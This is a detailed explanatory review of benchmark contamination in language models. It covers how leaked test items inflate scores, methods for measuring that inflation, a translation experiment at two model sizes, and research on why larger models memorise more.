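# Benchmark contamination and model size: why larger models gain more from leaked test items, and what new items change

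## What contamination does to a score, and how its link with model size is measured

Benchmark contamination is the presence of test questions, whole or in part, in a language model's training data. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with known answers, meant to measure how well a model answers questions it has not seen before. If the questions were in the training data, the model can answer from memory, and its score rises without a matching rise in ability. Several experiments have found that this false gain is larger in larger models. If that is generally true, contamination widens the measured gap between large and small models and makes extra size look more useful than it is.

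A language model is a very large mathematical function that predicts the next token of a text from the tokens before it. A token is a piece of text, about three quarters of an English word on average. Training adjusts the function's numbers, called parameters, in small steps so that its predictions fit the training text better. A model's size is usually measured by its number of parameters. Developers first pre-train a model on an enormous body of text, mostly from the web, to produce a base model. They then post-train it on smaller collections of worked examples, conversations and tasks. Common benchmarks in this field include MMLU (multiple-choice questions from dozens of academic subjects), GSM8K (grade-school maths problems), MATH (competition maths) and HumanEval (short programming exercises). The score is usually the percentage of items a model gets right.

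### How test items reach the training data

Most benchmarks are in public repositories, where web crawlers can collect the files directly. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) lists some less direct routes: blog posts and solution write-ups that preserve a problem's structure, fine-tuning sets that have absorbed benchmark-like questions, and deliberate inclusion by developers seeking a higher leaderboard rank. *K2-Horizon* (2026), which presents a family of open-source models, adds artificial training data built from benchmark problems and public datasets that still contain their test sets. Its scan found matches in 88,625 documents, but no kind of data had matches in more than 0.026% of its documents.

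Even a small share like that can cover a good part of a test, because a test is tiny next to a training corpus. While preparing the post-training data described in *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), NVIDIA's engineers found counterparts for a quarter of the problems in MATH-500, a 500-item selection from MATH. Some were translations into Chinese, and some of those asked for a quantity derived from the original answer, such as the sum of a fraction's numerator and denominator. A model can still learn the answer from these samples, though they share almost no word sequences with the English originals. The engineers were able to remove them only because they had an AI judge compare meanings. On a trial set of disguised questions from Terminal-Bench, which tests command-line work, a check for literal overlap caught 26% and the judge caught 88%.

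Reworded equivalents of test items can be common in training data that has not been searched for them. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, searched the post-training data of the open model Olmo 3 and found equivalents for 76% of a test set from the programming contest site CodeForces, and for every item of MBPP, a benchmark of basic Python problems. *Gaperon* (2025), which presents a French-English model family, reports that literal matching missed some leaked MMLU questions because the web copy was formatted differently, and that some of the questions it flagged were false alarms.

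### Inflation as a difference of differences

It is easier to show that test items leaked than to measure how much the leak raised a model's score. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) describes a test in which four public base models each answered a benchmark question and then kept generating text. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced other questions from the same test, with their reference answers, covering 96% of HumanEval and 80% of GSM8K. For DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base, the figures were 9% and under 1%. When every reproduced item is marked wrong, ERNIE's average over 20 benchmarks falls from 85.2 to 68.6, and the model drops from first of the four to last. This 16.6-point drop does not measure the false gain, because ERNIE might have solved many of the reproduced items without having seen them. The adjustment also misses items that the model has partly memorized but cannot reproduce.

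What one wants to know is the score the same model would have had without the leak. The nearest thing to it is a clean twin: a second model of the same size, trained in the same way on the same data minus the test items. The contaminated model's lead over its twin on the leaked items is a gain, but part of that gain may be honest. Solved maths problems are decent study material, and a model that has read a few thousand of them may get slightly better at maths in general. Such an improvement would also appear on comparable questions that neither model has seen, so it has to come off:

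inflation = (contaminated model's score on leaked items − twin's score on leaked items) − (contaminated model's score on unseen items − twin's score on unseen items)

Kocyigit and Yildirim (2026) use this quantity in *The Impact of Post-training on Data Contamination*, with GSM8K as the leaked test and GSMPlus as the comparison. The scale effect is the tendency of inflation to grow with the number of parameters. An invented example with two model sizes shows the arithmetic.

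| | Twin, leaked items | Contaminated, leaked items | Twin, unseen items | Contaminated, unseen items | Inflation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small model | 40 | 52 | 40 | 42 | 12 − 2 = 10 |
| Large model | 70 | 85 | 70 | 73 | 15 − 3 = 12 |

In this example, the larger model's score is inflated by two points more than the smaller one's, which is a modest scale effect. The leaked scores alone show a gap of 33 points between the two models, but the twins are 30 points apart.

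The formula's weak point is its reliance on "comparable" items. GSMPlus consists of edited GSM8K problems, so a model that has memorised the originals may also score higher on GSMPlus. Unseen items from the same benchmark have a similar flaw. Spiesberger and colleagues trained models on reworded equivalents of some items and saw accuracy on other, held-out items of the same benchmark rise by up to 22 percentage points, while related benchmarks mostly did not benefit. A gain that narrow is unlikely to reflect better maths or programming ability. But the second bracket of the formula subtracts it as if it were real improvement, so the formula underestimates the inflation. Using a different benchmark for comparison avoids this problem but introduces differences in difficulty and format.

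### Copies, dose and the length of training

Leaks of the same test can differ greatly in strength. Copies are the number of times a leaked item appears in the training data, and dose is the share of all training text that consists of leaked items. The same number of copies is a smaller dose for a model trained on more text, and models of different sizes are normally trained on different amounts. In 2022 the developers of the Chinchilla model found that the best way to divide a fixed computing budget between parameters and text was to use about 20 tokens per parameter. Training at that ratio is called compute-optimal training.

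In *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) trained models of 34 million to 344 million parameters on 20 tokens per parameter and added the MATH test, about 1.4 million tokens long, to the training data. The smallest model reads 680 million tokens, so one copy of the test makes up roughly 0.2% of its training data. For the largest model, one copy makes up roughly 0.02%. Anyone comparing sizes therefore has to choose what to hold fixed. If the number of copies is the same, the test is a smaller share of the larger model's data, and keeping the share the same requires more copies for the larger model. A third option is to give both models identical data, as Kocyigit, Briakou and colleagues (2025) did in *Overestimation in LLM Evaluation*, a translation experiment with models of 1 and 8 billion parameters. The number of copies and the share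 then match, but the smaller model gets eight times as much text per parameter. None of the three choices is neutral, and much of the disagreement in this literature comes from them.

Few developers still stop at the compute-optimal amount of training text, because a smaller model trained for longer is cheaper to run. Training on many times more text than the compute-optimal amount is called overtraining. According to *Open-weight models*, a statistics page from the research group Epoch AI, the ratio of training data to parameters in models with downloadable weights grew 3.1-fold a year from 2022 to August 2025, and recent models stood at about 20 times the Chinchilla ratio. Epoch AI's *training tokens per parameter* table includes Llama 3-70B, at 214 tokens per parameter, and Qwen2.5-32B, at 554.

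The same table shows that "size" is ambiguous. Many recent models are mixtures of experts, which use only a fraction of their parameters for any one token. Kimi K2 has about a trillion parameters in total, of which 32 billion are active at a time. It was trained on 15.5 tokens per total parameter, which is less than Chinchilla's ratio, or 484 per active parameter. It is not clear which count matters for memorising test items, and most controlled experiments have avoided the question by using models without experts.

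### Three ways to measure

The most direct method is to train two models the same way, except that researchers add test items to the training data of one. Any gap between their scores is then caused by the leak. Schaeffer and colleagues trained a separate model for every combination of five sizes and nine contamination levels, from no copies to 3,162, which took so much computing that they used only very small models. Kocyigit, Briakou and colleagues cut their computing by more than half by starting each contaminated run from a checkpoint of the clean one.

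Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues (2025), in *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?*, saved compute in a different way and reached 1.6 billion parameters. They divided a pool of benchmark questions into groups, leaked each group a different number of times within one training run, and held out 10,000 questions. The held-out group replaces the twin as the baseline, provided the groups are equally hard, which they may not be. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) repeated the experiment and suggests that differences between the groups, rather than leakage, may explain some of its results. Bordt and colleagues also found near-duplicate questions in all the common benchmarks. They had to filter these out first, because a held-out question could otherwise closely resemble a leaked one.

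Even well-run experiments of this kind have limits. The leaks are artificial and usually verbatim. Schaeffer and colleagues trained only one model per combination, and the error bars in Kocyigit and Yildirim's study leave out variation between training runs, so a small difference between two model sizes may be due to chance.

Researchers who have access to the training data but no budget for new training can split the benchmark into contaminated and clean items after the model is trained. Singh, Kocyigit and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation data contamination in LLMs*, searched the training data of existing models of up to 65 billion parameters for stretches of text from each test item. They marked items above a chosen level of overlap as contaminated, then compared the score on the whole benchmark with the score on the clean remainder. They call the difference the estimated performance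 gain. This method can be used to study real leaks, and much larger models than could be trained for an experiment. As Singh and colleagues point out, the result is a correlation. Items that circulate on the web may be easier, or about better-known things, in which case even a model that had never seen them would do better on them. Researchers using this method have no otherwise identical model, trained without those items, for comparison.

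The threshold also matters. If it is too low, maths problems are flagged for stock phrases such as "a mosaic with chips of". Sometimes there is no clean part left to compare with. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that overlap on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, was so high that Meta's engineers could not get a good estimate.

The remaining method is to compare a model's score on an old test with its score on a new one, as researchers did with GSM1k, a freshly written counterpart to GSM8K. This requires no access to training data, so outsiders can apply it to closed commercial models. If the new test is slightly harder, though, every model will look contaminated. *ConStat* (Dekoninck, Müller and Vechev, 2024) corrects for this by using reference models' results on the original test and a comparison test to work out what original score normally goes with a given comparison score.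 In the paper's illustration, a model gets 60% on the comparison test, and an ordinary model with that score would be expected to get 37% on the original. The model actually gets 72%, so contamination is estimated to have added 35 points.

Such an excess can also arise without leaked items, when a developer trains many versions of a model and releases whichever does best on the old test. Dekoninck and colleagues deliberately count this as contamination, which is a broader definition than the one used here. Leaks among the reference models pull the estimate towards zero. If larger models are less affected by whatever makes the new test harder, the comparison could also hide a real effect of size.

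### Points, percentages and headroom

Suppose the inflation figures are sound. Whether they grow with size can still depend on the unit. In the invented example the small model gained 10 points and the large one 12. As a percentage of the score each would have had without memorising anything (42 and 73), the order reverses, with 24% for the small model and 16% for the large one. A common third unit is the share of headroom, headroom being the distance from the clean score to the maximum:

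share of headroom gained = (leaked score − clean score) / (maximum − clean score)

The small model had 58 points of headroom and gained 17% of it. The large one had 27 and gained 44%.

A good argument supports this last unit. Suppose a model has memorised a fraction r of the leaked items, regardless of whether it could have solved them. It gets those right and does as well as usual on the rest, so its leaked score is the clean score plus r times the headroom, and the formula returns r. The gain in points also depends on the clean score. If two models have both memorised half the items, one with a clean score of 40 gains 30 points and one with a clean score of 70 gains only 15. The argument relies on a strong assumption, though, since easy items may well be easier to memorise.

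Hake (2001), in *Lessons From the Physics-Education Reform Effort*, used the same formula to compare physics courses whose students started from different levels. A class that goes from 44% to 63% has gained 19 of a possible 56 points, or 0.34. Hake preferred this measure because it had no significant link with the starting score across 62 courses. But Nissen, Talbot and colleagues (2016), in *A comparison of normalized gain and Cohen's d for analyzing gains*, found that across 89 courses it favoured groups that started high, enough to change conclusions about who had learned more. Larger models also start high, so if the same bias applies to them, headroom shares will tend to show an effect of model size where gains in points show none.

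The results of Bordt and colleagues for compute-optimal models show that the choice of unit can change which model appears to gain more. With 4 copies of each leaked question, the 1.6-billion-parameter model gains more than the 350-million-parameter model in all three units. With 32 copies, the smaller model gains more points (44 against 40) but a slightly smaller share of its headroom (80% against 83%). At 144 copies, every model scores around 96% on the leaked questions, so the remaining differences are a poor measure of memory.

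Researchers disagree about what determines how much contamination inflates a score. Some point to model size, because a model with more parameters can store more of its training data. Others give more weight to training volume, and expect that enough fresh text will make even a large model forget the leaked items. Inflation may also depend on how much room each model had left to improve on a particular test, which could explain most of the link with size. Researchers also disagree about how much it helps to use new items, meaning those written or first published after a model's training data was collected. Some think new items remove the effect of size, since no model can have memorised a question that was not yet available. Others are more cautious and expect them to remove only part of it, because habits learned from an old test can still help on a new test in the same style.

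## One experiment with leaked and new translations at two model sizes

To settle either disagreement, researchers need to train models of different sizes with and without a leak and score them on both the leaked items and new ones. Kocyigit and colleagues did this in a translation experiment with models of 1 and 8 billion parameters (1B and 8B). They leaked the 2023 test of a yearly translation competition into the training data, then scored the models on both that test and the 2024 test. With 100 copies leaked late in training, inflation was about three times as large in the 8B model as in the 1B model. The leak also more than doubled the 8B model's lead over the 1B model on the 2023 test, but increased its lead on the 2024 test by only about a point.

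### The models and the leaks

WMT, the Conference on Machine Translation, publishes new test sentences with human reference translations every year. The experiment used WMT'23 as the leaked test and WMT'24 as the new test. The leaked test covered 13 translation directions: six out of English, six into English, and Czech to Ukrainian.

The team first checked whether the training data already contained the tests. They split each item into runs of eight tokens, searched the training data for these runs and extended every match as far as possible. If the longest match covered more than 70% of either the source sentence or its translation, they removed the item from the test. This removed about a tenth of the test data. Most of the removed items matched on one side only. The few that matched on both sides were generally simple sentences of a kind common online, such as "I give this book 10 stars!"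 The team removed 162 items from WMT'24.

They then trained a clean model of each size on the same 325 billion tokens. Each contaminated run started from a checkpoint of the clean model of the same size and kept the original data order, so the two models were identical until the leaked data was added.

The team leaked the source sentences alone, the translations alone, or both together in the prompt format they used at test time. They inserted 1, 10 or 100 copies of each item early, midway or late in training, or spread them evenly over the run. This made more than 40 contaminated conditions. For each model size, they used only one set of starting parameter values and one ordering of the data, because repeating every condition with others would have cost too much. Some of the differences below are therefore due to chance, and the design gives no direct way to measure how much.

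### What a BLEU point is worth

Papineni, Roukos and colleagues proposed BLEU in their 2002 paper *BLEU*. The metric scores a translation by how many of its words and short word sequences also appear in a human reference translation, and it penalizes output that is too short. Scores run from 0 to 100 (0 to 1 in the original paper), and few translations reach the maximum unless they are identical to a reference.

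This makes the metric unusually sensitive to leaks. A good translation that uses different words from the reference gets only a middling score. In a trial by Papineni and colleagues, a human translator scored about 26 against two references and 35 against four. A model that reproduces the reference from memory scores close to 100. Memorizing references can therefore raise even a very good translation model's BLEU score well above what skill alone could achieve.

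Small differences in BLEU are also hard to interpret. *Navigating the Metrics Maze* (Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues, 2024) compared score differences with human judgements for 6,530 pairs of translation systems. When BLEU put one system ahead by 1.8 points, human judges agreed about 75% of the time, rising to 85% at 3.35 points. For two versions of the same system, a 2-point lead matched the human ranking about 90% of the time, but for unrelated systems it did barely better than chance. A contaminated model and its clean counterpart are closely related, so BLEU should be fairly reliable for comparing them. It is less reliable for comparing the 1B model's rise with the 8B model's. Kocmi and colleagues did not have the data to tell whether a step from 20 to 21 means as much as a step from 60 to 61, and Kocyigit and colleagues warn that the same BLEU change at different levels does not correspond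 to the same change in quality.

### Results on the leaked test

When both the source sentences and their reference translations leaked, the average rise in BLEU was 2.5 times as large for the 8B model as for the 1B model. The largest rises in a single translation direction were about 30 points at 8B and 8 or 9 points at 1B. Kocyigit and colleagues call the whole rise inflation, including any real gains in translation ability.

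Leaking only one side did much less. With 100 copies inserted late, the average change over the 13 directions was as follows.

| What leaked | 1B model | 8B model |
|---|---|---|
| Source sentences only | +0.1 | −0.3 |
| Translations only | +0.6 | +1.1 |
| Both, in the prompt format | +5.2 | +14.6 |

The first row also gives a rough idea of the noise. Source sentences alone should hardly help a model produce the reference, yet the 8B model's scores in individual directions changed by −1.9 to +1.7 points. A change of a point or two in one direction could therefore easily be noise, but the average difference of nine points between the two sizes is far too large for that.

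Test sets on the web often keep the source sentences and translations in separate files, so the prompt format is close to a worst case. The team also leaked one copy of both sides late in training, as separate texts. The two texts were either in the same training batch (the group of texts a model processes in one step) or in different batches. Both versions raised scores more than leaking translations alone but less than the prompt format, and the effect was larger when the texts shared a batch. The extra gain over translations alone was bigger at 8B. Perhaps a larger model is better at connecting two texts that were never presented as a pair, though the effects of a single copy are small.

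Leaked translations can inflate scores more when a model learns them as answers. In *When Flores Bloomz Wrong*, Tan, Chen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned an 8B Llama model on FLORES, a test that has the same sentences in some 200 languages. They used only pairs with English on one side and trained until the model had severely memorised the material. BLEU then also rose in most directions between two non-English languages, by up to 16 points, although the model had never trained on those pairs. Tan and colleagues attribute this to memorised target text. In the WMT experiment, by contrast, the translations-only leak was plain text with no request to translate, which may be why the models reproduced so little of it at test time.

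When both the source text and its translation leaked, more copies raised scores further. Extra copies of one side alone made no significant difference. An early leak produced the highest peaks right after the models trained on it, but spreading the copies evenly over training had the largest overall effect. This may be partly because training software usually limits how far a single step can move the parameters (gradient clipping), and a concentrated leak would reach that limit more often than a scattered one.

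A model also evidently needs some knowledge of a language to benefit much from leaked test items in it. The team leaked FLORES items in Acehnese, Wolof and Yoruba, three languages they had deliberately left out of the training data. Even with 100 copies, the 8B model's scores rose by at most 3 points immediately after the leak, and its final scores were below 2 BLEU, about the same as without the leak.

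In the main results, the percentage gain was larger for translation out of English, even though the models are generally better at translating into English. In the late, 100-copy condition, the 8B model gained 14.9 points over an average clean score of 19.0 out of English, and 13.9 points over 26.4 into English.

The gap between the two sizes is smaller on MetricX, a neural network fine-tuned on human ratings of translations. Its Hugging Face page describes the output as a predicted error score from 0 to 25, where lower is better. With 100 late copies, the average error on the leaked test fell by 1.6 points for the 1B model (from 8.8 to 7.2) and by 2.2 for the 8B model (from 5.8 to 3.6). The larger model's gain was about 1.3 times the smaller model's, compared with 2.8 times for BLEU in the same condition. Kocyigit and colleagues think the metric's limited range is the likely reason, and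 the 8B model did start closer to zero. Relative to its starting error, the 8B model still improved twice as much, by 38% compared with 19% for the 1B model.

A better MetricX score does not prove better translation skill, since a reference recalled from memory is also a good translation. Learned metrics such as MetricX can also disagree with BLEU. In the FLORES experiment by Tan and colleagues, COMET, another learned metric, fell for nearly all target languages while BLEU mostly rose. They suspect that memorising some sentences made the model worse at translating the others.

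### The same models on new translations

Testing a model on other sentences can show how much of its score comes from memory. Bloomz, a 7-billion-parameter model whose fine-tuning data included FLORES, is an extreme case. Tan and colleagues measured unusually high BLEU scores, between 40 and 90, for its FLORES translations into several languages, including Malayalam, Odia and Tamil. It scored almost zero when translating English into those three languages on two other datasets.

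The WMT'24 scores allow the same check at two model sizes. Five translation directions have results for both years. The table lists the clean score, then the score with 100 copies of the WMT'23 source and target texts added late in training.

| Direction | 1B, leaked test | 1B, new test | 8B, leaked test | 8B, new test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English–German | 21.7 → 28.7 | 17.4 → 19.2 | 31.0 → 47.6 | 24.0 → 26.1 |
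| English–Russian | 13.4 → 19.2 | 10.6 → 12.2 | 15.4 → 27.6 | 13.2 → 16.9 |
| English–Ukrainian | 12.9 → 18.8 | 11.4 → 12.9 | 22.0 → 40.3 | 18.9 → 21.9 |
| English–Japanese | 4.5 → 6.0 | 12.4 → 14.6 | 5.0 → 9.9 | 17.6 → 21.4 |
| Czech–Ukrainian | 11.2 → 17.6 | 14.4 → 16.6 | 20.4 → 37.3 | 22.6 → 24.8 |
| Mean | 12.8 → 18.1 | 13.2 → 15.1 | 18.7 → 32.5 | 19.3 → 22.2 |
| Mean rise | 5.3 | 1.9 | 13.8 | 2.9 |

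Inflation, measured as the rise on the leaked test minus the rise on the new one, is 3.4 BLEU points for the 1B model and 10.9 for the 8B model, or 3.2 times as much. For the rise on the leaked test alone, the ratio is 2.6, so the scale effect is somewhat stronger under the stricter definition.

Someone who didn't know about the leak would overestimate the 8B model's lead over the other model. Without the leak, the 8B model leads by 6.0 points on the old test and 6.1 on the new one. With the leak, it leads by 14.5 points on the old test and 7.1 on the new one. Testing on new sentences therefore removes about seven eighths of the false increase.

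The mean rise on the leaked test is larger at 8B than at 1B, whichever unit is used. As a percentage of the clean score, it is 42% at 1B and 74% at 8B. As a share of headroom, it is 6% at 1B and 17% at 8B.

The warning about comparing BLEU at different levels matters less here, because the two models had nearly the same clean scores in two of the directions. On the leaked English–Russian test, the clean scores were 13.4 and 15.4, and the 8B model gained about twice as much as the 1B model (12.2 points against 5.7). On English–Japanese, the clean scores were 4.5 and 5.0, and the 8B model gained more than three times as much (4.9 against 1.5). Differences in headroom therefore cannot explain the 8B model's larger gains either.

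Both clean models score far higher on the new Japanese test than on the old one, so the tests themselves, or the way the scoring split Japanese text into words, must have differed a lot. WMT'24 is a later test in the same series, and nobody adjusted it to match WMT'23 in difficulty. Without Japanese, the inflation figures rise to 4.5 points for the smaller model and 13.3 for the larger one, which is still about three times as much.

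### Where the rise on the new test comes from

Neither model had the WMT'24 translations in its training data, yet both improved on them. The most likely reason is that the leaked test, which consisted of human translations in the languages concerned, was high-quality training data for the task, as Kocyigit and colleagues suggest. Repeating the calculation for smaller numbers of late copies supports this explanation. The figures are means over the same five directions, with inflation calculated before rounding.

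| Copies | 1B: leaked rise | 1B: new rise | 1B: inflation | 8B: leaked rise | 8B: new rise | 8B: inflation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 1.4 | −0.4 | 1.9 | 1.7 | 0.1 |
| 10 | 3.3 | 1.7 | 1.6 | 7.7 | 2.6 | 5.2 |
| 100 | 5.3 | 1.9 | 3.4 | 13.8 | 2.9 | 10.9 |

With one copy, the models gained about as much on the new test as on the leaked one, so there was hardly any inflation and no clear scale effect. (Without Japanese the figures are 0.1 and 0.8.) Going from 10 copies to 100 added only 0.2 points at 1B and 0.4 at 8B on the new test, but 2.0 and 6.1 on the leaked test. We would expect this pattern if a model learns most of what it can from a set of translations in the first few readings, and after that mainly memorizes the exact wording.

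Pairing source sentences with their translations matters for the new test as well. With 100 late copies, the source sentences alone raised the 8B model's WMT'24 average by 0.2 points, the translations alone by 0.9, and the pairs by 2.9.

An earlier experiment shows that language models learn to translate from pairs of this kind. In *Searching for Needles in a Haystack*, Briakou, Cherry and Foster (2023) found more than 30 million translated sentence pairs in the training data of PaLM, a large Google model whose developers had not set out to include any. They then trained small versions of PaLM with and without the detected pairs. At 1B parameters, removing the pairs lowered the average score for translation into English from widely used languages by 7.4 BLEU when the prompt contained no examples. At 8B, the loss was around 2 or 3 points. The pairs improved real translation skill, and the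 larger model benefited less. Removing millions of pairs is very different from adding one test many times, but the result suggests that learning from translations need not favour larger models.

So the rise on the new test is a real gain, and the formula is right to exclude it from inflation. An evaluator who wants to know how well the contaminated model translates should count it. By the thresholds of Kocmi and colleagues, human judges would agree with the ranking in more than three quarters of cases for differences of 1.9 and 2.9 points. Part of the gain may be limited to similar tests, though, because the leaked items came from the same series as the new test and used the same prompt format, and the team had no unrelated test to check this.

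On the new test, the 8B model gained about one and a half times as many BLEU points as the 1B model, but as a percentage of the clean score the gains were almost the same, 14% at 1B and 15% at 8B. A difference of one BLEU point from single training runs is weak evidence. It also nearly disappeared when the 100 copies came midway through training, with new-test scores rising 1.1 points at 1B and 1.2 at 8B. The much larger difference on the leaked test is more reliable.

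The experiment tested only two sizes, so it cannot show how inflation changes between or beyond them, and Kocyigit and colleagues say the trend may not hold above 8B. It also cannot show that the number of parameters caused the difference in inflation, because the 1B model also had eight times as much training text per parameter.

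## The view that size drives inflation because larger models memorise more

The 8B model in the translation experiment had about three times as much inflation as the 1B model. The most common explanation is that larger models have better memories, which combines four claims: that a larger model can store more text, needs fewer exposures to store an item, forgets it more slowly, and uses what it has stored more effectively when tested on it. The evidence is strong for storage and learning speed, weaker for forgetting, and very limited for use.

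### Storage

The best-known evidence on memorisation comes from models that are now several generations old. In *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*, Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022) tested GPT-Neo models with 125 million to 6 billion parameters on passages from the Pile, the public text collection used to train them. They gave each model the beginning of a passage and checked whether it produced the next 50 tokens exactly. On a sample weighted towards passages that appear many times in the Pile, a tenfold increase in model size added 19 percentage points to the share of passages reproduced.

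A large model might also continue a passage correctly because it is generally good at predicting text. To check this, Carlini and colleagues gave the same passages to GPT-2 models, which were trained on other web text. A GPT-2 model completed about 6% of them, mostly number sequences and stock phrases, while a GPT-Neo model of similar size completed 40%. Larger GPT-2 models did no better than smaller ones, so GPT-Neo's improvement with size was due to memorisation.

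The weighting makes the effect look bigger than it is for ordinary text. On a random sample, the 6B model completed 7% of passages and the 125M model 4%. The choice of training data can also outweigh size. OPT-66B was trained on deduplicated data that only partly overlapped with the Pile, and it reproduced less of the Pile than the smallest GPT-Neo model. *A Comparative Analysis of LLM Memorization at Statistical and Internal Levels* (2026) covers newer models with up to 32 billion parameters, from Pythia, OpenLLaMA and three generations of OLMo. It reports that the memorised share rises roughly with the logarithm of size within each family. More capable models did not always memorise a larger share.

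These experiments measure storage and recall together. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues isolated storage by training small models on random strings (*How much do language models memorize?*, 2025). A string of 64 tokens, each drawn at random from 2,048 possibilities, contains 64 × 11 = 704 bits of information. General knowledge doesn't help to predict it, so any improvement over chance must come from memory. As the researchers added more strings, the total that each model stored levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. Storing the parameters as 32-bit instead of 16-bit numbers raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83.

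Other experiments give lower figures. *Physics of Language Models* (2024) puts the limit at about 2 bits per parameter for made-up biographical facts that a model has seen 1,000 times. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports 0.78 bits for random labels. The figure evidently depends on the material and the training, but in each case capacity grows roughly in proportion to the number of parameters.

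### Speed

In *Memorization Without Overfitting*, Tirumala, Markosyan and colleagues (2022) trained models of 125 million to 13 billion parameters on repeated passes over 103 million tokens of Wikipedia text. Larger models needed fewer passes to predict 90% of the tokens correctly. This also held when all sizes used the same learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the parameters.

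Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) confirmed this in *Hubble* with a more modern design. They inserted book passages, biographies and test items up to 256 times each into a training set of 500 billion tokens, then trained models of 1 and 8 billion parameters on it. At the same number of copies, the 8B model memorised more in every category, and its memorisation became measurable at fewer copies. In a shorter run on 100 billion tokens, a single copy raised accuracy on leaked items from three of the tests.

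Larger models' greater capacity does not explain why they memorise faster, because extra capacity does not by itself make each exposure more effective. Nguyen, Norman and Reddy (2026), in *Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers*, trained transformers, the type of network behind nearly all current language models, on 100,000 strings of 100 random bits, some far more frequent than others. Larger models again memorised a given string sooner, even though random bits contain no grammar or meaning that a better model could use.

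Practice seems to be part of the explanation. Models needed fewer exposures to memorise the strings they learned late in training than those they learned early. When the researchers replaced all the strings with new ones halfway through, accuracy fell to chance, then recovered much faster than it had first risen. The largest one-layer model, with 57 million parameters, learned some of the new strings from a single exposure. The models had apparently learned a general way of telling strings apart that they could reuse for new ones. This speed-up followed the same curve at every size but continued for longer in larger models.

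Training settings can hide the effect of size on memorisation. *TRAP* (2026) describes training Pythia models of 70 million to 1 billion parameters on small datasets. When the 1B model had a learning rate a tenth of the 70M model's, it appeared to memorise less. With the same settings, every model eventually memorised the material, and they differed mainly in speed. Developers usually give larger models lower learning rates, so comparisons between released models may understate the effect of size alone.

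### Forgetting

Tirumala and colleagues also interrupted training to show each model a batch of new text once, then carried on with the usual data. Accuracy on the batch fell quickly and then levelled off, and it stayed higher in larger models. They conclude that larger models forget less. However, a larger model would also have predicted more of this text correctly without ever seeing it, and the researchers did not subtract this baseline. Some of the difference may therefore not come from memory.

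Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Why Larger Models Learn More*, provide better evidence. They trained models of 4 million to 4 billion parameters on ordinary text and mixed in examples of made-up tasks, such as comparing arbitrary tokens according to a hidden order. When they inserted 100 examples every 100 steps, larger models retained more of what they had learned until the next insertion. In small models, training on ordinary text largely undid this learning, so they had to start almost from scratch with each new batch of examples.

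The researchers traced this to interference between training steps. They measured how much ordinary text pushed the part of the network that handled the comparison task along the direction that mattered for the task. On a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 means the same direction, the average was 0.10 in the 20M model, though it varied widely from step to step, and below 0.0001 in the 1B model. The made-up tasks had rules that a model could learn, so the experiment did not test memorising alone. But leaked test items, like those tasks, are rare and appear at long intervals, so the same mechanism should help a larger model keep them.

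### Use

A model can store an answer and still get the question wrong. In experiments by Carlini and colleagues, the 6B model completed 33% of the passages when it saw 50 tokens of preceding text, but 65% when it saw 450. It reproduced much of what it had stored only when given a long stretch of preceding text. Many test questions are short, so they may not give a model enough text to recall a stored answer.

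In *Data Contamination*, Magar and Schwartz (2022) measured how well a model memorises leaked test items separately from how much it uses them. They worked with BERT, an early language model that learns by filling in masked words, in a base version with about 110 million parameters and a large version with about 340 million. They mixed Wikipedia text with labelled items from SST-5, a test that asks for a sentence's sentiment on a five-step scale. They defined memorisation as the model's advantage on leaked items over unseen ones when filling in a masked label. They then fine-tuned the model for the task and measured the advantage again, calling it exploitation. Exploitation is the same as inflation, measured against unseen items from the same test.

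With 200 copies and 60 million tokens of Wikipedia text, BERT-base reached 60 points of memorisation and almost 40 of exploitation. With 100 copies and 600 million tokens, memorisation was still 15 points but exploitation was below one point, so the model had stored some of the labels but gained almost nothing from them.

BERT-large memorised more than BERT-base with almost every amount of Wikipedia text, but it did not always gain more from the leaked labels. BERT-base gained 2 to 6 points when there was little Wikipedia text, and less as the amount increased. BERT-large gained nothing at first, then 2 to 4 points once there were 300 million tokens or more. Perhaps a larger model needs more general training before it can use leaked labels. That would favour larger models today, since all models now train on far more text, but differences of a few points between two obsolete models are weak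 evidence. Models trained to fill in blanks also memorise much less than those trained to predict the next token. Carlini and colleagues found that a 3B fill-in-the-blank model reproduced 3.5% of passages that appeared 100 times in its training data, compared with 53.6% for a 2.7B GPT-Neo, which predicts the next token.

Newer results confirm that memorising an item can fail to help a model when the item appears in another form. Wei and colleagues leaked items from WinoGrande, a test of common-sense reasoning, into training data as multiple-choice questions, then tested the models on them as sentences with a blank. Accuracy fell as the number of leaked copies rose, and the models did worse on these items than on items that had not been leaked. Models trained on paraphrases of MMLU questions, but not on the originals, could not answer the originals.

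### The MATH experiment

Schaeffer and colleagues trained five models, with 34 million to 344 million parameters, on data that included copies of the MATH test, then measured their scores on it. The test's problems require a written solution. The copies replaced part of the web text, so the total amount of text stayed the same. A problem counts as solved if the model's final answer is mathematically equivalent to the reference answer. They first had to help fix the standard scoring software, which was marking about 30% of the reference solutions as wrong. Without the fix, a model that recited the entire test would have scored only about 70%.

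With up to 10 copies of the leaked test items, scores stayed close to those of the clean models, which solved almost nothing. At around 100 copies, scores jumped to near the maximum. Larger models did better, and differences in room to improve cannot explain why, because models of every size started near zero.

The loss on the reference solutions also fell as copies increased. Loss measures how little probability a model gives to the correct next token, so lower is better. At every number of copies, the leak reduced the loss by a larger factor in larger models. (Schaeffer and colleagues write that the ratio of contaminated to clean loss grows with size. That would mean a smaller benefit, so they presumably mean the inverse.)

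Because the larger models read more text, the same number of copies is a smaller dose for them.

| Copies of the test | Dose, 34M model | Dose, 344M model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2% | 0.02% |
| 10 | 2% | 0.2% |
| 100 | 21% | 2% |
| 316 | 65% | 6% |

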